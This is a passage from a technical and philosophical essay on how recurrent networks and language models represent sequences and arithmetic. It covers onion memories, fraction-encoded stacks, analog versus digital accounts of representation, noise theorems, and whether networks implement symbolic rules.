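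In *Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models*, Dräger (2026) trained networks to repeat eight tokens two to four times and then stop, without feedback. Simple recurrent networks kept the number of remaining steps in a linear subspace. Changing the state at the end of one copy made them stop one copy early, and the whole output was correct for 94.4 percent of new sequences. In linear *state space models*, a family of recurrent networks now widely used again, the stopping time depended on angles in 64 rotating planes. When each plane was turned by a separate amount, the models still copied almost all the tokens correctly but stopped in the right place at most 5 percent of the time. These experiments tested what determines when the networks stop, not how they store the tokens, so they don't show whether a state space model with feedback would learn an onion representation.

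### A stack in a single fraction

Theorists had a similar idea long before anyone found it in a trained network. *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1992) proved that recurrent networks whose values are fractions can simulate every Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Two *stacks* can replace the machine's tape, one for each side of the position it is reading. A stack is a list in which one can add, read or remove only the top item.

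Bates (2026), in *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks*, explains the construction and turns it into working code. A whole stack of zeros and ones becomes one number v, written in base 4. Each 0 becomes the digit 1, each 1 becomes the digit 3, and the top of the stack comes first after the point. The stack 1, 0, 1 is then 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 55/64, or about 0.859. The operations need only simple arithmetic:

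- To add a bit a on top, replace v with (v + 2a + 1)/4.
- To read the top, compute 4v − 2 and cut the result off at 0 and 1.
- To remove the top bit a, replace v with 4v − 2a − 1.

Reading v = 55/64 gives 1.44, which the cut-off turns into 1. Removing that bit leaves 7/16. Reading 7/16 gives −0.25, which the cut-off turns into 0, and removing that bit leaves 3/4, the code for a single 1.

The construction avoids the digits 0 and 2 to leave gaps, as *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) points out for a related encoding. If the top bit is 0, v lies between 1/4 and 1/2, and if it is 1, v lies between 3/4 and 1. A continuous function can therefore return exactly 0 on the first range and exactly 1 on the second. In ordinary binary notation, 0.0111… comes arbitrarily close to 0.1000, so no continuous function with a fixed slope could always return the first digit correctly.

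The stack and the onion both store many symbols in the same space at shrinking scales, and both read the largest symbol and then remove it. Adding to the stack shrinks everything already in it, so the newest item is always the largest and comes out first. The onion leaves old tokens in place and adds new ones at ever smaller scales, so the oldest comes out first. After each removal, the stack multiplies what is left by 4, which brings the next item up to the usual size. This lets the network use the same formulas at every step, whereas the onion has to keep track of the scale.

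The GRU's update formula could do the stack's adding step. With the gate fixed at 3/4 and a candidate of 1/3 for a 0 and 1 for a 1, the update gives v/4 + (2a + 1)/4. (The candidate can get very close to 1 but can't reach it.) But the repeat task needs the opposite order from a stack, and the trained networks closed their gates instead of holding them fixed.

The fraction encoding also starts from the symbols. Theorists first define a machine, then choose numbers to implement its steps, so the encoding is an uncontroversial example of what the realization reading claims. In the GRUs, researchers had to infer the symbols and scales after training, and about one in eight magnitude edits failed at size 64.

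The stack can grow without limit only if the precision of the numbers grows with it. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) adds that the encoding is highly sensitive to small changes in the network's weights, which would make it hard to learn by training. GRUs learned the onion representation by ordinary training, even with 16-bit numbers, but they never had to store more than nine tokens. Csordás and colleagues suggest that many entries of the state may store the sequence together, but they don't establish how long a sequence the state could hold this way.

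## Are these computations digital or analog?

An onion memory stores a list of separate tokens, which seems digital, but it stores them in the lengths of vectors, which seems analog. Philosophers have argued about mixed cases like this since the 1960s, mostly using clocks and old computers as examples. A ticking second hand, for instance, stops at only 60 positions, but it shows the time by its angle, as a smoothly sweeping hand does.

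### Four accounts of a ticking hand

Nelson Goodman opened the debate in *Languages of Art* (1968). In *Analog and Digital* (1971), Lewis restates Goodman's account for marks that stand for numbers, such as inscriptions, pointer positions or electrical pulses. Analog marks are *dense*, meaning that between any two that are not copies of each other, there could be another that is a copy of neither. Digital marks are *differentiated*, meaning that one can in theory determine exactly which marks are copies of a given mark and which number it stands for. A clock's sweeping hand is therefore analog, while a ticking hand is digital because there is no mark between one tick and the next.

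Lewis thinks this misclassifies some machines. Some analog computers took their inputs as settings of a variable resistor, with 137 ohms standing for the number 137. The resistor could be a wire with a sliding contact, or a switch that adds one-ohm resistors one at a time. The switch has a finite number of positions, but Lewis considers the computer analog either way. His other example is a machine that multiplies x by y by draining liquid from a container for a time proportional to x, at a rate proportional to y. If one-gram metal pellets replace the liquid, the amounts change in steps, but the machine works the same way.

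For Lewis, a representation of numbers is analog if it uses a magnitude that physics treats as basic, such as resistance, or one that is almost basic, such as resistance rounded to the nearest ohm. It is digital if the number depends arithmetically on several magnitudes that each take only a few well-separated values. A car's odometer is digital because its number depends on several wheels with ten positions each. A clock's ticking second hand shows seconds by its angle, rounded to the nearest 6 degrees, so it is analog. Lewis also allows representations that are neither.

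John Haugeland (1981) disagreed about the resistor. As Lavagnino explains in *Digital and Analog Texts*, Haugeland calls a device digital if it can read, write and copy its data perfectly, and analog if its copies are only approximate. He considered the stepped resistor as digital as a stack of silver dollars, even when a croupier counts the coins by the height of the stack. To keep copies perfect, Lavagnino notes, computer circuits keep pushing voltages towards a high or a low extreme, away from the middle range where a circuit could misread one value as the other. By Haugeland's standard, a ticking hand is digital if it always lands close enough to a tick for us to read the right second.

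Maley (2009), in *Analog and Digital, Continuous and Discrete*, sided with Lewis in separating "analog" from "continuous", and Maley (2020), in *Analog Computation and Representation*, gives a refined definition. A representation of a quantity Q is analog, with resolution r, if the amount of some property P specifies Q and the two always change together in the same direction (or always in opposite directions). If they increase together, this means that

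if P₁ < P₂ and |P₁ − P₂| ≥ r, then Q₁ < Q₂.

An analog representation can have limited resolution, so it can change in steps. A ticking second hand stays still between ticks, and a slight wobble when it lands doesn't represent a change in time, but a move to the next tick always represents a later time. A digital representation uses numerals instead. In binary, 9 is 1001 and 10 is 1010, so if each digit is stored as a voltage, going from 9 to 10 raises one voltage, lowers another and leaves two unchanged.

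Some historical evidence supports Maley. Lewis admitted that he didn't know which kind of resistor real machines used. Maley describes a rotating switch, adapted from a 1952 text by Korn and Korn, whose output voltage jumps between fixed levels. Analog computers used such parts alongside continuous ones, without converting anything into digits. Maley also cites Schonbein, who defends the older view because much of the engineering literature equates analog with continuous. But Schonbein allows that different accounts may suit different purposes.

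### What the accounts imply for the networks

Ordinary computer chips store each activation value as a binary numeral, so these networks are digital at the level of voltages. The activation values themselves could still be analog, because a representation can be digital at one level and analog at another. In Maley's example of the reverse, each binary digit in a chip is a small analog representation because the higher voltage stands for the higher digit.

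If we treat activation values as the magnitudes, the four accounts give the following results. The accounts discuss clocks, resistors and computers, so the entries for the networks are inferences from each account's definitions.

| Case | Goodman | Lewis | Haugeland | Maley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticking second hand | Digital | Analog | Digital | Analog |
| Circle of p points, k = 17 | Digital for the p points, analog for the whole circle | Probably neither | Digital if later layers reliably tell the points apart | Neither |
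| Pizza disc | As for the circle | Probably neither | Least reliable near the centre | Neither, as regards the sum |
| Weekday ring | Digital if the gaps are empty | Analog if the days count as numbers | Digital if later layers reliably tell the days apart | Analog if the order of the days matters |
| Onion memory | Digital for up to nine tokens | Analog for positions | Digital output, analog memory | Analog for positions, not for tokens |

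### A clock hand that jumps 17 places

On a circle for numbers modulo p, only p positions are occupied, but the network's operations are defined everywhere on it. For example, when k = 17 and p = 59, 0 and 7 are neighbours on the circle, and no token has its embedding at the point halfway between them. The clock's formulas could still add 1 to that point, rotating it by 17 places to the point halfway between 1 and 8. On Goodman's account, the circle is digital if only the 59 occupied points count as marks, and analog if every point that the formulas accept counts.

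Maley, in *Clarifying the Continuous and the Discrete*, argues that "continuous" and "discrete" are best treated as relative terms. This fits the circle, which is discrete relative to the network's inputs and continuous relative to its operations. Strict density would fail everywhere in a computer, because the machine can't store any value between two neighbouring ones. Lewis's example of a draining liquid has the same problem, because the liquid consists of molecules. Maley considers it an advantage that his account doesn't depend on whether anything in nature is truly continuous.

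Maley's account has a different difficulty with circles. A second hand that jumps 17 places, or 102 degrees, at every tick still visits all 60 positions before it repeats any, so someone could learn to read it. But it points to 102 degrees after one second and 48 degrees after four. A larger angle no longer means a later time, so this hand isn't analog in Maley's sense, and it isn't digital either because it has no digits.

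The circle with k = 17 works the same way. To get the number from its place on the circle, one multiplies the place by 7 and keeps the remainder after division by 59. That is probably too much arithmetic for the place to count as an almost basic magnitude, so Lewis would not call this circle analog. With k = 1, the place is the number, and the circle is analog on both accounts, with the reservation that the angle drops back to zero after 58, as a second hand's does once a minute.

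This reservation matters more for modular numbers than for time, because modular numbers can't be ordered by size in a way that agrees with addition. If 1 were greater than 0, adding 1 to both sides repeatedly would make 2 greater than 1, 3 greater than 2, and finally 0 greater than 58, so 0 would be greater than itself. The circle does reflect the group structure at every frequency, since adding a fixed number always rotates a point by a fixed angle.

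Some philosophers count a representation as analog if it mirrors the structure of what it represents. *Structural Representation is Analog Representation* extends Maley's approach to several dimensions so that it covers maps and photographs. On this view, a circle that represents numbers is analog if rotation can mirror addition as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. But binary numerals also preserve addition, given a correct procedure for adding them. The view therefore needs a further condition that circles meet and binary numerals don't, for instance that equal steps in the numbers correspond to equal movements of the representation.

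Networks with several circles look more digital. Lewis's definition requires several magnitudes that each take a few values. For addition modulo 91, a circle with seven positions and another with 13 would meet it, because both remainders are needed to identify the number. With a prime modulus such as 59, however, one circle is enough in exact arithmetic. The other circles only increase the margin by which the correct answer outscores the alternatives, so they are more like backup copies than additional digits.

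The pizza disc is harder to read than the circle. Modulo 59, the midpoints of all pairs of inputs form 1,770 points, with 30 on each of 59 lines, one for each sum. A point at the edge of the disc has to move sideways by about 0.027 to come closer to another line than to its own, but the innermost points have to move only 0.0007. Whether the disc is digital in Haugeland's sense therefore depends on how exact the network's values are, and on whether other circles separate the sums that are hard to tell apart near the center.

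The distance of a midpoint from the centre shrinks steadily as the two inputs move apart on the circle. If this distance represents their separation, the representation seems to be analog. But Maley's definition classifies only representations, and when the network adds, the separation is a nuisance that other parts of the network have to compensate for. The midpoint's direction represents the sum, and it has the same problem with order as the circle.

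### Days as names or as amounts

Whether Llama's ring of weekdays is digital depends largely on whether any activations fall between the days. Lewis describes how to divide a continuous magnitude into steps at a series of *transition points*. The steps are differentiated if the magnitude never comes near those points. Experiments with natural text suggest that Llama's weekday activations meet this condition, because they cluster around seven positions and none fall near the transition points. If so, the ring is digital on Goodman's account.

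Lewis would disagree, for the same reason as with the resistor. An angle rounded to the nearest seventh of a turn is still an almost basic magnitude. He would call the ring analog, as long as the days count as numbers from 0 to 6.

Gupta and colleagues report seven stable regions in which small errors have little effect, much as a chip's circuits keep voltages away from the middle range. These regions would support classifying the computation as digital in Haugeland's sense. To show that the network restores its signals as a chip does, one would have to check that a slightly displaced representation of Monday ends up closer to the usual one several layers later. A small effect on the output wouldn't be enough to show this, because a later layer can ignore an error without removing it.

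On Maley's account, whether the ring is analog depends on what it represents. If the network uses the angle to work out that Wednesday comes two days after Monday, the ring resembles a ticking clock hand and is analog within one week. If the network uses the seven points only to tell the days apart, the points function as names and the angle represents no quantity. The same ring could serve both purposes in different layers. Katz, whom Maley also discusses, concludes more generally that whether a representation is digital or analog depends on how the system uses it. The user need not be a person, so it could be the later layers of the network.

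### Names and amounts in the same vector

The onion combines both kinds of representation in one vector. A token's scale falls with its position in the sequence, and Maley's definition explicitly covers quantities that fall as others rise. Positions only come in whole steps, which the definition also allows. The scale is therefore an analog representation of order. (This is clearest when all entries of the vector shrink at the same rate, which they need not do in the trained networks.)

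The token's direction, by contrast, behaves like a symbol in two respects. Training assigns each of the 30 tokens a vector, and nothing about the tokens makes one direction more suitable than another. A vector between two tokens' directions also doesn't represent an intermediate token.

A single coordinate of an onion also resembles a numeral. In the example with A B A, the first coordinate was 1.01, which records that A is in the first and third places. Maley writes a digital number as a sum of digits multiplied by powers of a base, and 1.01 has that form:

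1 × 10⁰ + 0 × 10⁻¹ + 1 × 10⁻².

But a digital computer would store the digits 1, 0 and 1 in three separate parts of its memory, whereas the onion stores only their sum. To recover the digits, the network has to compare amounts, and each additional place requires more precise values.

A hard disk produces something similar as a by-product of overwriting data. According to a description by Peter Gutmann that Lavagnino quotes, writing a one over a zero leaves a magnetic value of about 0.95, and writing a one over another one leaves about 1.05. The drive reads both as 1. With special equipment, one can recover the overwritten data from this difference, though earlier layers leave progressively smaller traces. The drive is digital because it discards these differences, whereas an onion network has to use them because they encode the rest of its list.

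The network's output is still digital, at least in Haugeland's sense. At each step the network outputs one of 30 tokens and receives a clean copy of it as its next input, even if there were small errors in its state. But the clean copy doesn't correct the errors in its memory. With the toy model's factor of 0.4, the ninth token's weight is 0.4⁸ times the first token's, or about 0.07 percent of it. If the network subtracts the first token with an error of 0.1 percent, the remaining error is larger than the ninth token's weight.

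### What noise does to an analog memory

Maass and Orponen's *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations* and Maass and Sontag's *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets* are theoretical papers on what recurrent networks can compute if their values are never exact. In both, the network reads a string of symbols and holds a state, which is a list of numbers within fixed limits. Noise randomly changes the state at every step. After reading the string, the network accepts or rejects it.

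A *language* here is any set of strings. The network recognizes a language with reliability ρ if it accepts every string in the set with probability at least ½ + ρ and every other string with probability at most ½ − ρ. The same ρ must hold for strings of every length. A language is *regular* if a machine with a fixed, finite number of states can recognize it by reading one symbol at a time. For example, the set of number sequences whose total is 0 modulo 59 is regular, because the machine only has to remember the running total modulo 59, which takes 59 states. The set of sequences whose second half repeats the first is not regular, because the machine would have to remember halves of any length.

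Maass and Orponen prove that if a noisy analog system recognizes a language with some reliability ρ > 0, the language is regular. They assume that the noise has a *piecewise uniformly continuous* probability density. This means the possible states can be divided into finitely many regions within which nearby states have nearly the same density, and how near they must be doesn't depend on where the noise started from. The theorem holds however weak the noise is. The fraction encoding of a stack lets a network with exact values simulate any Turing machine, but this is no longer possible with any noise of this kind.

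In the other direction, they prove that for every regular language over two symbols, there is a number η > 0 such that a recurrent analog network can recognize the language with perfect reliability if noise never changes any coordinate of the state by more than η.

Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve, has no such maximum. Large errors are rare but always possible, and Maass and Sontag show that this makes a great difference. They consider networks of the form

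new state = σ(W · old state + input + noise),

where σ is a function that keeps the values within limits. Their theorem requires that the noise can carry every state into one common region, and that its density is at least some constant c₀ > 0 for every shift that leads there. A system with such noise can recognize a language L over a finite set of symbols U if and only if

L = E₁ ∪ U\*E₂,

where E₁ and E₂ are finite sets of strings, and U\*E₂ contains every string that ends with a member of E₂. So apart from a finite number of exceptions, only the last few symbols of a string can matter. Such a network can recognize the strings of zeros and ones that end with 0, but not those that begin with 0, although remembering the first symbol takes just one bit. It can't keep a running total modulo 59 either, since that depends on every number in the sequence.

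The proof relies on the network gradually forgetting earlier symbols. Because every state can land in the common region, each step has at least some probability c of producing a state that does not depend on the past. After r more symbols, the first symbol can change the probability of acceptance by at most (1 − c)ʳ, but being right with probability at least 1/2 + ρ requires a difference of at least 2ρ. If c is 0.01, being right 90 percent of the time requires a difference of 0.8, which is impossible after 23 more symbols. Being right 51 percent of the time becomes impossible after 390.

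In practice, the limit can be much further away. Suppose a recurrent network keeps a running total modulo 59 as a point on a circle, where neighbouring totals are 6.1 degrees apart, and each step adds a Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. Uncorrected errors accumulate, and after 37 steps the typical accumulated error is half the gap between neighbouring totals. If the network moves the point back to the nearest of the 59 positions after every step, it makes a mistake only when a single error is larger than half the gap, which happens about once in a billion steps. The network will still fail on a sufficiently long sequence, as the theorem requires, but the chance of a mistake in a sequence of a thousand numbers is about one in a million. This correction makes a memory digital in Haugeland's sense, and it works whether or not the positions lie on a circle.

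The harm an error does depends on more than its distance. Maass and Orponen point out that noise that moves a value x into a narrow range around −x seems less harmful than noise that scatters it over a range ten times as wide around x. On the pizza disc, for example, moving a midpoint straight through the centre to the opposite side doesn't change the answer, while a much smaller sideways shift can.

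### Layers, rounding and the length of an onion

The theorems on languages concern networks that process sequences of unlimited length, whereas clock and pizza networks add two numbers in a fixed number of layers, so errors have little chance to accumulate. Maass and Sontag prove that noise need not limit a network with a fixed number of layers. Given any noiseless layered circuit whose units each output one of two values, they construct a noisy analog network with the same number of units that reproduces the circuit's output, for any tolerance and any permitted probability of failure. They multiply all the weights and thresholds by a large factor, which drives each unit so far towards one of its two extremes that the noise rarely brings it back.

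ReLU units have no upper extreme, so this construction doesn't cover clock and pizza networks. Their answers stay correct if noise shifts each logit by less than half the right answer's lead over the runner-up. With circles at k = 3, 17 and 44, the ideal clock has a lead of 1.06, so its answer is safe from shifts of less than 0.53. The ideal pizza's lead is 0.16 for two numbers that differ by 10, which reduces that limit to 0.08. According to Maass and Orponen, most designs that withstand noise average the outputs of many copies of a noisy unit. Several circles provide similar redundancy, though they widen the lead more than exact copies would.

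Trained networks on a computer have rounding errors, but the same value always rounds the same way, so these errors are not random noise. Neither of the two papers deals with rounding, but counting states leads to Maass and Orponen's conclusion for recurrent networks with finite precision. A GRU with 64 values of 16 bits each has at most 2¹⁰²⁴ states, so it is a finite-state machine, even though its formulas look smooth, and can recognize only regular languages.

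Maass and Sontag's stricter limit doesn't apply here. Rounding errors are bounded as long as the network's values are, and a network can remember its first symbol indefinitely by keeping one unit near one of two extremes. Rounding therefore resembles bounded noise, under which networks can still recognize any regular language.

The number of states is also a poor guide to how much an onion can hold. There are about 2 × 10¹³ sequences of one to nine tokens from a set of 30, so 45 bits are enough to number them, and the GRU's state has 1,024. The onion reaches its limit sooner than this suggests because each token has a smaller weight than the one before. With a factor of 0.4, making the values ten times as precise adds only about two and a half tokens. In the common half-precision format, values between 1 and 2 are about 0.001 apart, but the ninth token's weight is only 0.00066, so a single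 coordinate that starts at 1 would lose that token. The trained GRUs could keep it, which fits the suggestion that they spread a sequence over many entries.

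## Are symbols realized in the geometry, or do they only approximate it?

A chip runs programs on voltages, so the continuous values in a neural network don't rule out that it computes with symbols. The argument that the networks in this report do so has three premises:

1. A network's activations sort into classes, each of which stands for one discrete value, such as a number, a day or a letter.
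2. Swapping one class for another changes the answer as a symbolic rule predicts.
3. A system whose states behave in this way implements the rule.

Llama's month arithmetic fits the first two premises fairly well, since swapping the starting month or the interval nearly always gave the predicted answer. The third premise is a philosophical claim about what "implements" means.

The argument goes back to 1988, when Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn criticized neural networks as models of the mind. As Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) explain in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Fodor and Pylyshyn started from the fact that anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". The design of a symbol system guarantees this ability, but the design of the networks of the time did not. This criticism led to *implementationalism*, the view that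 a network can match the abilities of a symbol system only by containing one.

### Letters and positions inside a vector

*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called DISCOVER to look for symbol systems in trained networks. DISCOVER tests for the *tensor product representation*, a format that Paul Smolensky, a coauthor of the paper, introduced in 1987. In this format, a symbolic structure consists of *fillers* in *roles*. In "cats chase dogs", "cats" fills the role of subject.

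Every filler and every role has its own vector. To combine the two, one multiplies each value of the filler by each value of the role, which gives a table of numbers. Suppose that A is (1, 2), B is (3, 1), the role "first" is (1, 0) and the role "second" is (0, 1). The table for AB then has A's values in its first column and B's in its second, and the table for BA has them the other way round. Simply adding the letters would give (4, 3) for both. The full formula is

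encoding = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b,

where ⊗ forms the table for filler fᵢ and role rᵢ, and W and b turn the summed table into a vector. W can also stretch and rotate the result, so the columns need not be visible in the final list of numbers.

DISCOVER fits this formula to the activations of a trained network. The researchers then replace the activations with the formula's output and check whether the rest of the network still gives the right answer.

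They first tried this on networks of four designs that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. When each letter's role was its position counted from both ends, the network's output was entirely right for 97.3 percent of lists in the worst combination of design and task, and for over 99 percent in the other eleven. The formula failed when all letters had the same role. It also did worse when a letter's role was the pair of letters around it, even though it then had 729 roles to fit instead of 21, so the successes don't come simply from having many adjustable numbers.

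The team then gave GPT-OSS-20b, a language model from OpenAI with public weights, six tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and grammar. They replaced its activations for the task's input in every layer, and average accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points on any task. They could also edit single parts. Subtracting "polite, describing the object" and adding "polite, describing the subject" made the model treat "The economists stopped the polite tourists" as "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 kinds of edit, 90 percent had the intended effect.

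A formula could do this well by storing every combination of filler and role as a separate item, without any system for combining them. To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues fitted the formula without some combinations, such as the letter C in third place, and then tested it on them. It usually did much better than guessing which of the withheld letters went where. For GPT-OSS, the exception was arithmetic, the task closest to the cases in this report.

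The experiments support the first two premises only for how a network represents its input. GPT-OSS still had to do the arithmetic after the replacement, and McCoy and colleagues leave open how networks produce and process these structures. A model could store "6" and "8" as separate symbols and then add them using angles.

### What it takes to implement a rule

For the third premise, the most developed account comes from Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They treat both the network and the rule as causal models, meaning sets of variables together with functions that compute some variables from others. The network implements the rule if interventions on the two match. The theory behind this is causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes as a common language for research on the inner workings of networks. Its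 central condition is

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

Here L is the network, H is the rule, and i is an intervention on the network. Run gives the values of all variables after the computation finishes, τ translates the network's values into the rule's, and ω translates interventions. Changing the network and then translating the result must therefore give the same values as making the corresponding change in the rule.

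Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task from animal psychology. The input is two pairs of objects, and the task is to decide whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. A natural rule checks each pair for a match and compares the two results. In a small network they built by hand, two units compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁) for the first pair. If the objects match, both units are zero. Otherwise, exactly one is positive. "The first pair matches" therefore translates as "these two units are equal", and setting both to zero makes the rest of the network behave as if the pair matched.

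Trained networks are rarely this tidy. When researchers trained a network on the task, they couldn't find the rule's variables in any groups of units, but found them after rotating the activation space. Geiger and colleagues therefore allow a *translation*, which redescribes the network in new variables without losing information, before looking for the rule's variables. Whether a network implements a rule then depends on which translations one allows.

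They show how odd the result can be with a circuit that has one part for "the first pair matches" and another for the final answer, but none for the second pair. Those two values determine whether the second pair matches, so the circuit can be redescribed as having a variable for it. But setting this variable requires replacing the function that computes the final answer. If such free translations are allowed, the circuit implements the three-step rule, even though it arguably never checks the second pair by itself.

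### The triviality objection

If we can translate physical states into symbols freely enough, almost anything implements any rule. Hilary Putnam made an argument of this kind in 1988. Suppose a wall is in a slightly different physical state every second, and we label the first state "0", the second "1" and so on up to "58", then start again at "0". Under this translation the wall counts modulo 59, but only because we chose the labels after the fact.

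David Chalmers replied that an implementation needs more than a matching sequence of states. The system must have separate parts that correspond to the parts of the computation, and these must affect one another as the computation requires, even in situations that never arise. The wall fails this test because nobody can set it to 7 and have it go on to 8. Networks seem to pass it, since researchers can set their values and watch the answer change.

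Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the problem returns for networks if the map between network and rule can be any reversible function. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a list, which may be infinite.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
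- The steps of the algorithm fit into the network's layers.
- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, one can map the network onto *any* algorithm for the task so that every interchange intervention has the predicted effect.

Modular addition gives an example of this. Suppose a network gets every sum modulo 59 right, and someone claims that it computes u = 2a and v = a − b, then subtracts v from u. This algorithm would give the correct answers, because 2a − (a − b) = a + b. For 10 + 3, u is 20 and v is 7. For 4 + 9, u is 8. If we replace u in the first sum with 8, the claimed algorithm predicts 8 − 7 = 1.

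An unrestricted map can make the prediction come true. The values u = 8 and v = 7 belong to the sum 4 + 56, so the map inserts the whole activation for 4 + 56, and the network outputs 1. This works for every swap and requires only that the network give correct answers and have a separate activation for each pair.

An ideal clock would prevent this after its multiplication step, because only a + b remains and all 59 pairs with the same sum share one activation. One could still use the trick earlier, when the network holds both numbers.

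Such maps can be found in practice. Sutter and colleagues trained flexible reversible networks to serve as maps and tested them on new examples. In small untrained networks with random weights, swaps for the three-step rule about pairs succeeded over 80 percent of the time. They also studied Pythia, a family of language models with public copies from many stages of training, on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". Swaps based on a simple rule for choosing the right name worked perfectly in untrained models. In these cases, much of the success attributed to the model must come from the map.

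Geiger and colleagues qualify the result by noting that the required maps were hard to learn. This was true of one of the three algorithms in the task about pairs, the one in which the network only copies the first object before computing the answer. Swap accuracy for this algorithm stayed around 50 percent, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to a map that was too small.

### Which maps should count?

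The usual remedy is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. A rotation applies the same transformation to every activation, so it can't be tailored to each pair of inputs. In the Pythia experiments, linear maps reached near-perfect accuracy only after the model had learned the task. The interchange interventions on Llama's months and sums also used linear directions, so the theorem doesn't undermine them.

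But this remedy excludes the onion. In the GRUs with 64 values, swaps of linear subspaces almost never worked, while magnitude edits usually did. It would be strange to say that these networks store no tokens just because their code is not linear. Geiger and colleagues mention the onion as a clearly non-linear case, though they knew of no similar one in a pretrained large language model.

An onion memory can meet a requirement that limits how symbols combine into a vector instead of how they are read back. The memory is a sum of token vectors, each scaled by a factor for its position. This makes it a tensor product representation whose roles are, in the simplest case, single numbers such as 1, 0.1 and 0.01. According to McCoy and colleagues, a linear procedure can recover the fillers (here, the token vectors) exactly if the role vectors are *linearly independent*, meaning that none is a weighted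 sum of the others. Single numbers never are, since 0.1 is a tenth of 1. The onion's symbols therefore combine by a linear formula, but reading them back takes a non-linear procedure.

The formula is also short compared with the number of sequences it covers. At size 64, the edits use a vector for each of the 30 tokens and four lists for the scales, a total of 2,176 numbers for about 20 trillion possible sequences.

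Even if a short formula works on new examples, one must also check that the same kind of map fails on an untrained network, because Sutter and colleagues' maps also worked on new examples. The onion edits should pass this check, because they only add a scaled difference between two token vectors and so have little capacity to solve the task themselves. However, they don't identify the code uniquely, since they also worked in the largest GRUs, which have a separate subspace for each position. The network stores the same tokens in the same order under either description, so the claim that it stores symbols doesn't depend on which description is right.

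Geiger and colleagues instead accept even the unrestricted definition of implementation, but argue that an implementation explains little unless it helps predict what the system will do with new inputs. If we think a child uses the three-step rule to solve the pairs task with shapes and faces, we should expect her to solve it with arrows as well. Such predictions require that the states we pick out are ones the system itself uses on new inputs.

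Llama's addition does well by this standard, because states from month questions also produced the predicted totals in most plain sums, though sometimes with 100 added. A map built only for month questions would give no reason to expect this.

### What the rule leaves out

Smolensky argued in *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism* (1988) that symbolic rules describe neural networks only approximately. McCoy and colleagues call this view *limitivism*, because networks would match a symbol system exactly only in some limit, such as unlimited training or no noise. It conflicts with Fodor and Pylyshyn's view and with *eliminativism*, the view that theories of cognition can do without symbols.

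For the networks in this report, the geometry arguably describes what the network does, and the rule is an approximation. The networks operate on continuous quantities such as angles and distances, which affect behaviour in ways the rule doesn't mention. A description that also covers this behaviour is more accurate.

The pizza algorithm provides the best evidence. On a 12-hour clock face, 10 + 3 and 6 + 7 both give 1, so they are equivalent under the rule for addition. But the midpoint of 10 and 3 is 0.26 from the centre and the midpoint of 6 and 7 is 0.97, so on a single ideal circle the right answer's lead over the runner-up is 3.7 times as large for 6 + 7. If that lead is 4.6 logits for 6 + 7, the network makes 1 about 100 times as probable as the runner-up, but only 3.4 times as probable for 10 + 3. This difference can't be derived from the rule, but one formula from the geometry predicts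 it for every pair. In the trained pizza network of Zhong and colleagues, the right answer's logit did depend mainly on a − b, the difference between the two numbers being added.

Peter Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces is a more general version of the geometric view. It treats concepts as regions in a space and similarity as closeness. This suits months and weekdays, where neighbours on the circle are also neighbours in the calendar and receive most of the leftover probability. It suits modular addition less well, because distance on the circle indicates which answers the network might confuse, not which numbers are alike. On the circle with k = 17, 0 lies next to 7, but nothing in the addition table makes 7 more like 0 than 1 is. Another training run may produce a different frequency and different neighbours.

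The standard reply to the geometric argument is that every physical implementation has properties that its rule leaves out. A simple adding circuit takes longer when a carry passes through many digits, and noise occasionally flips a bit, but we still say it adds. On this view, the pizza algorithm's uneven confidence is just a property of the implementation.

I think this reply works if the network's behaviour is only its highest-scoring answer, but it is weaker if the probabilities count too. A language model often samples its next word from these probabilities, so a smaller lead for the right answer produces more wrong answers. Training also adjusts the probabilities, not just the top answer. By contrast, an adding circuit's delay normally doesn't change the sum.

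The realization reading must also allow for error, because on many accounts a state represents something only if it could *mis*represent it. But when a network gets a sum wrong, we can always describe a more complicated rule that it follows perfectly, mistakes included. Geiger and colleagues point out that calling the result a mistake means preferring a simple rule that fits slightly less well. They prefer the simple rule because simple rules tend to predict more. For the pizza algorithm, this preference does little to settle the question, because the geometric formula is also simple and predicts both the network's answer and its confidence.

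McCoy and colleagues side with limitivism, partly because their edits to GPT-OSS worked only 90 percent of the time. This is weak evidence, since an imperfectly fitted formula could also cause the failures. They put more weight on another result. Language models seem to gather information about a sentence at the full stop, so the team trained a separate network to reconstruct sentences from the activation there. It got 71 percent of complex sentences exactly right from the activations in GPT-OSS's middle layer, and 96 percent from DISCOVER's approximations, which it had never seen in training. They conclude that the model holds an imperfect version of a symbolic structure, which the formula cleans up.

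Similarly, replacing the modulo-113 network's logits with the fitted clock formula lowered the loss. That network only had to add, so the formula probably removed only interference. But a language model also uses the full stop to prepare for the next sentence, and whatever it stores there for this purpose would act as noise for a network that only reconstructs the preceding sentence. The 25-point gap could therefore mean that the symbols are imprecise, or that precise symbols share the vector with other information.

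### Do the two readings answer different questions?

David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation: *computational* (what problem a system solves), *algorithmic* (what representations and steps it uses) and *implementation* (what physically carries them out). Perhaps the symbolic and geometric readings are compatible because they describe different levels. For modular addition, the problem is symbolic by definition, the clock and the pizza are algorithms for solving it, and the chip physically carries out the computation.

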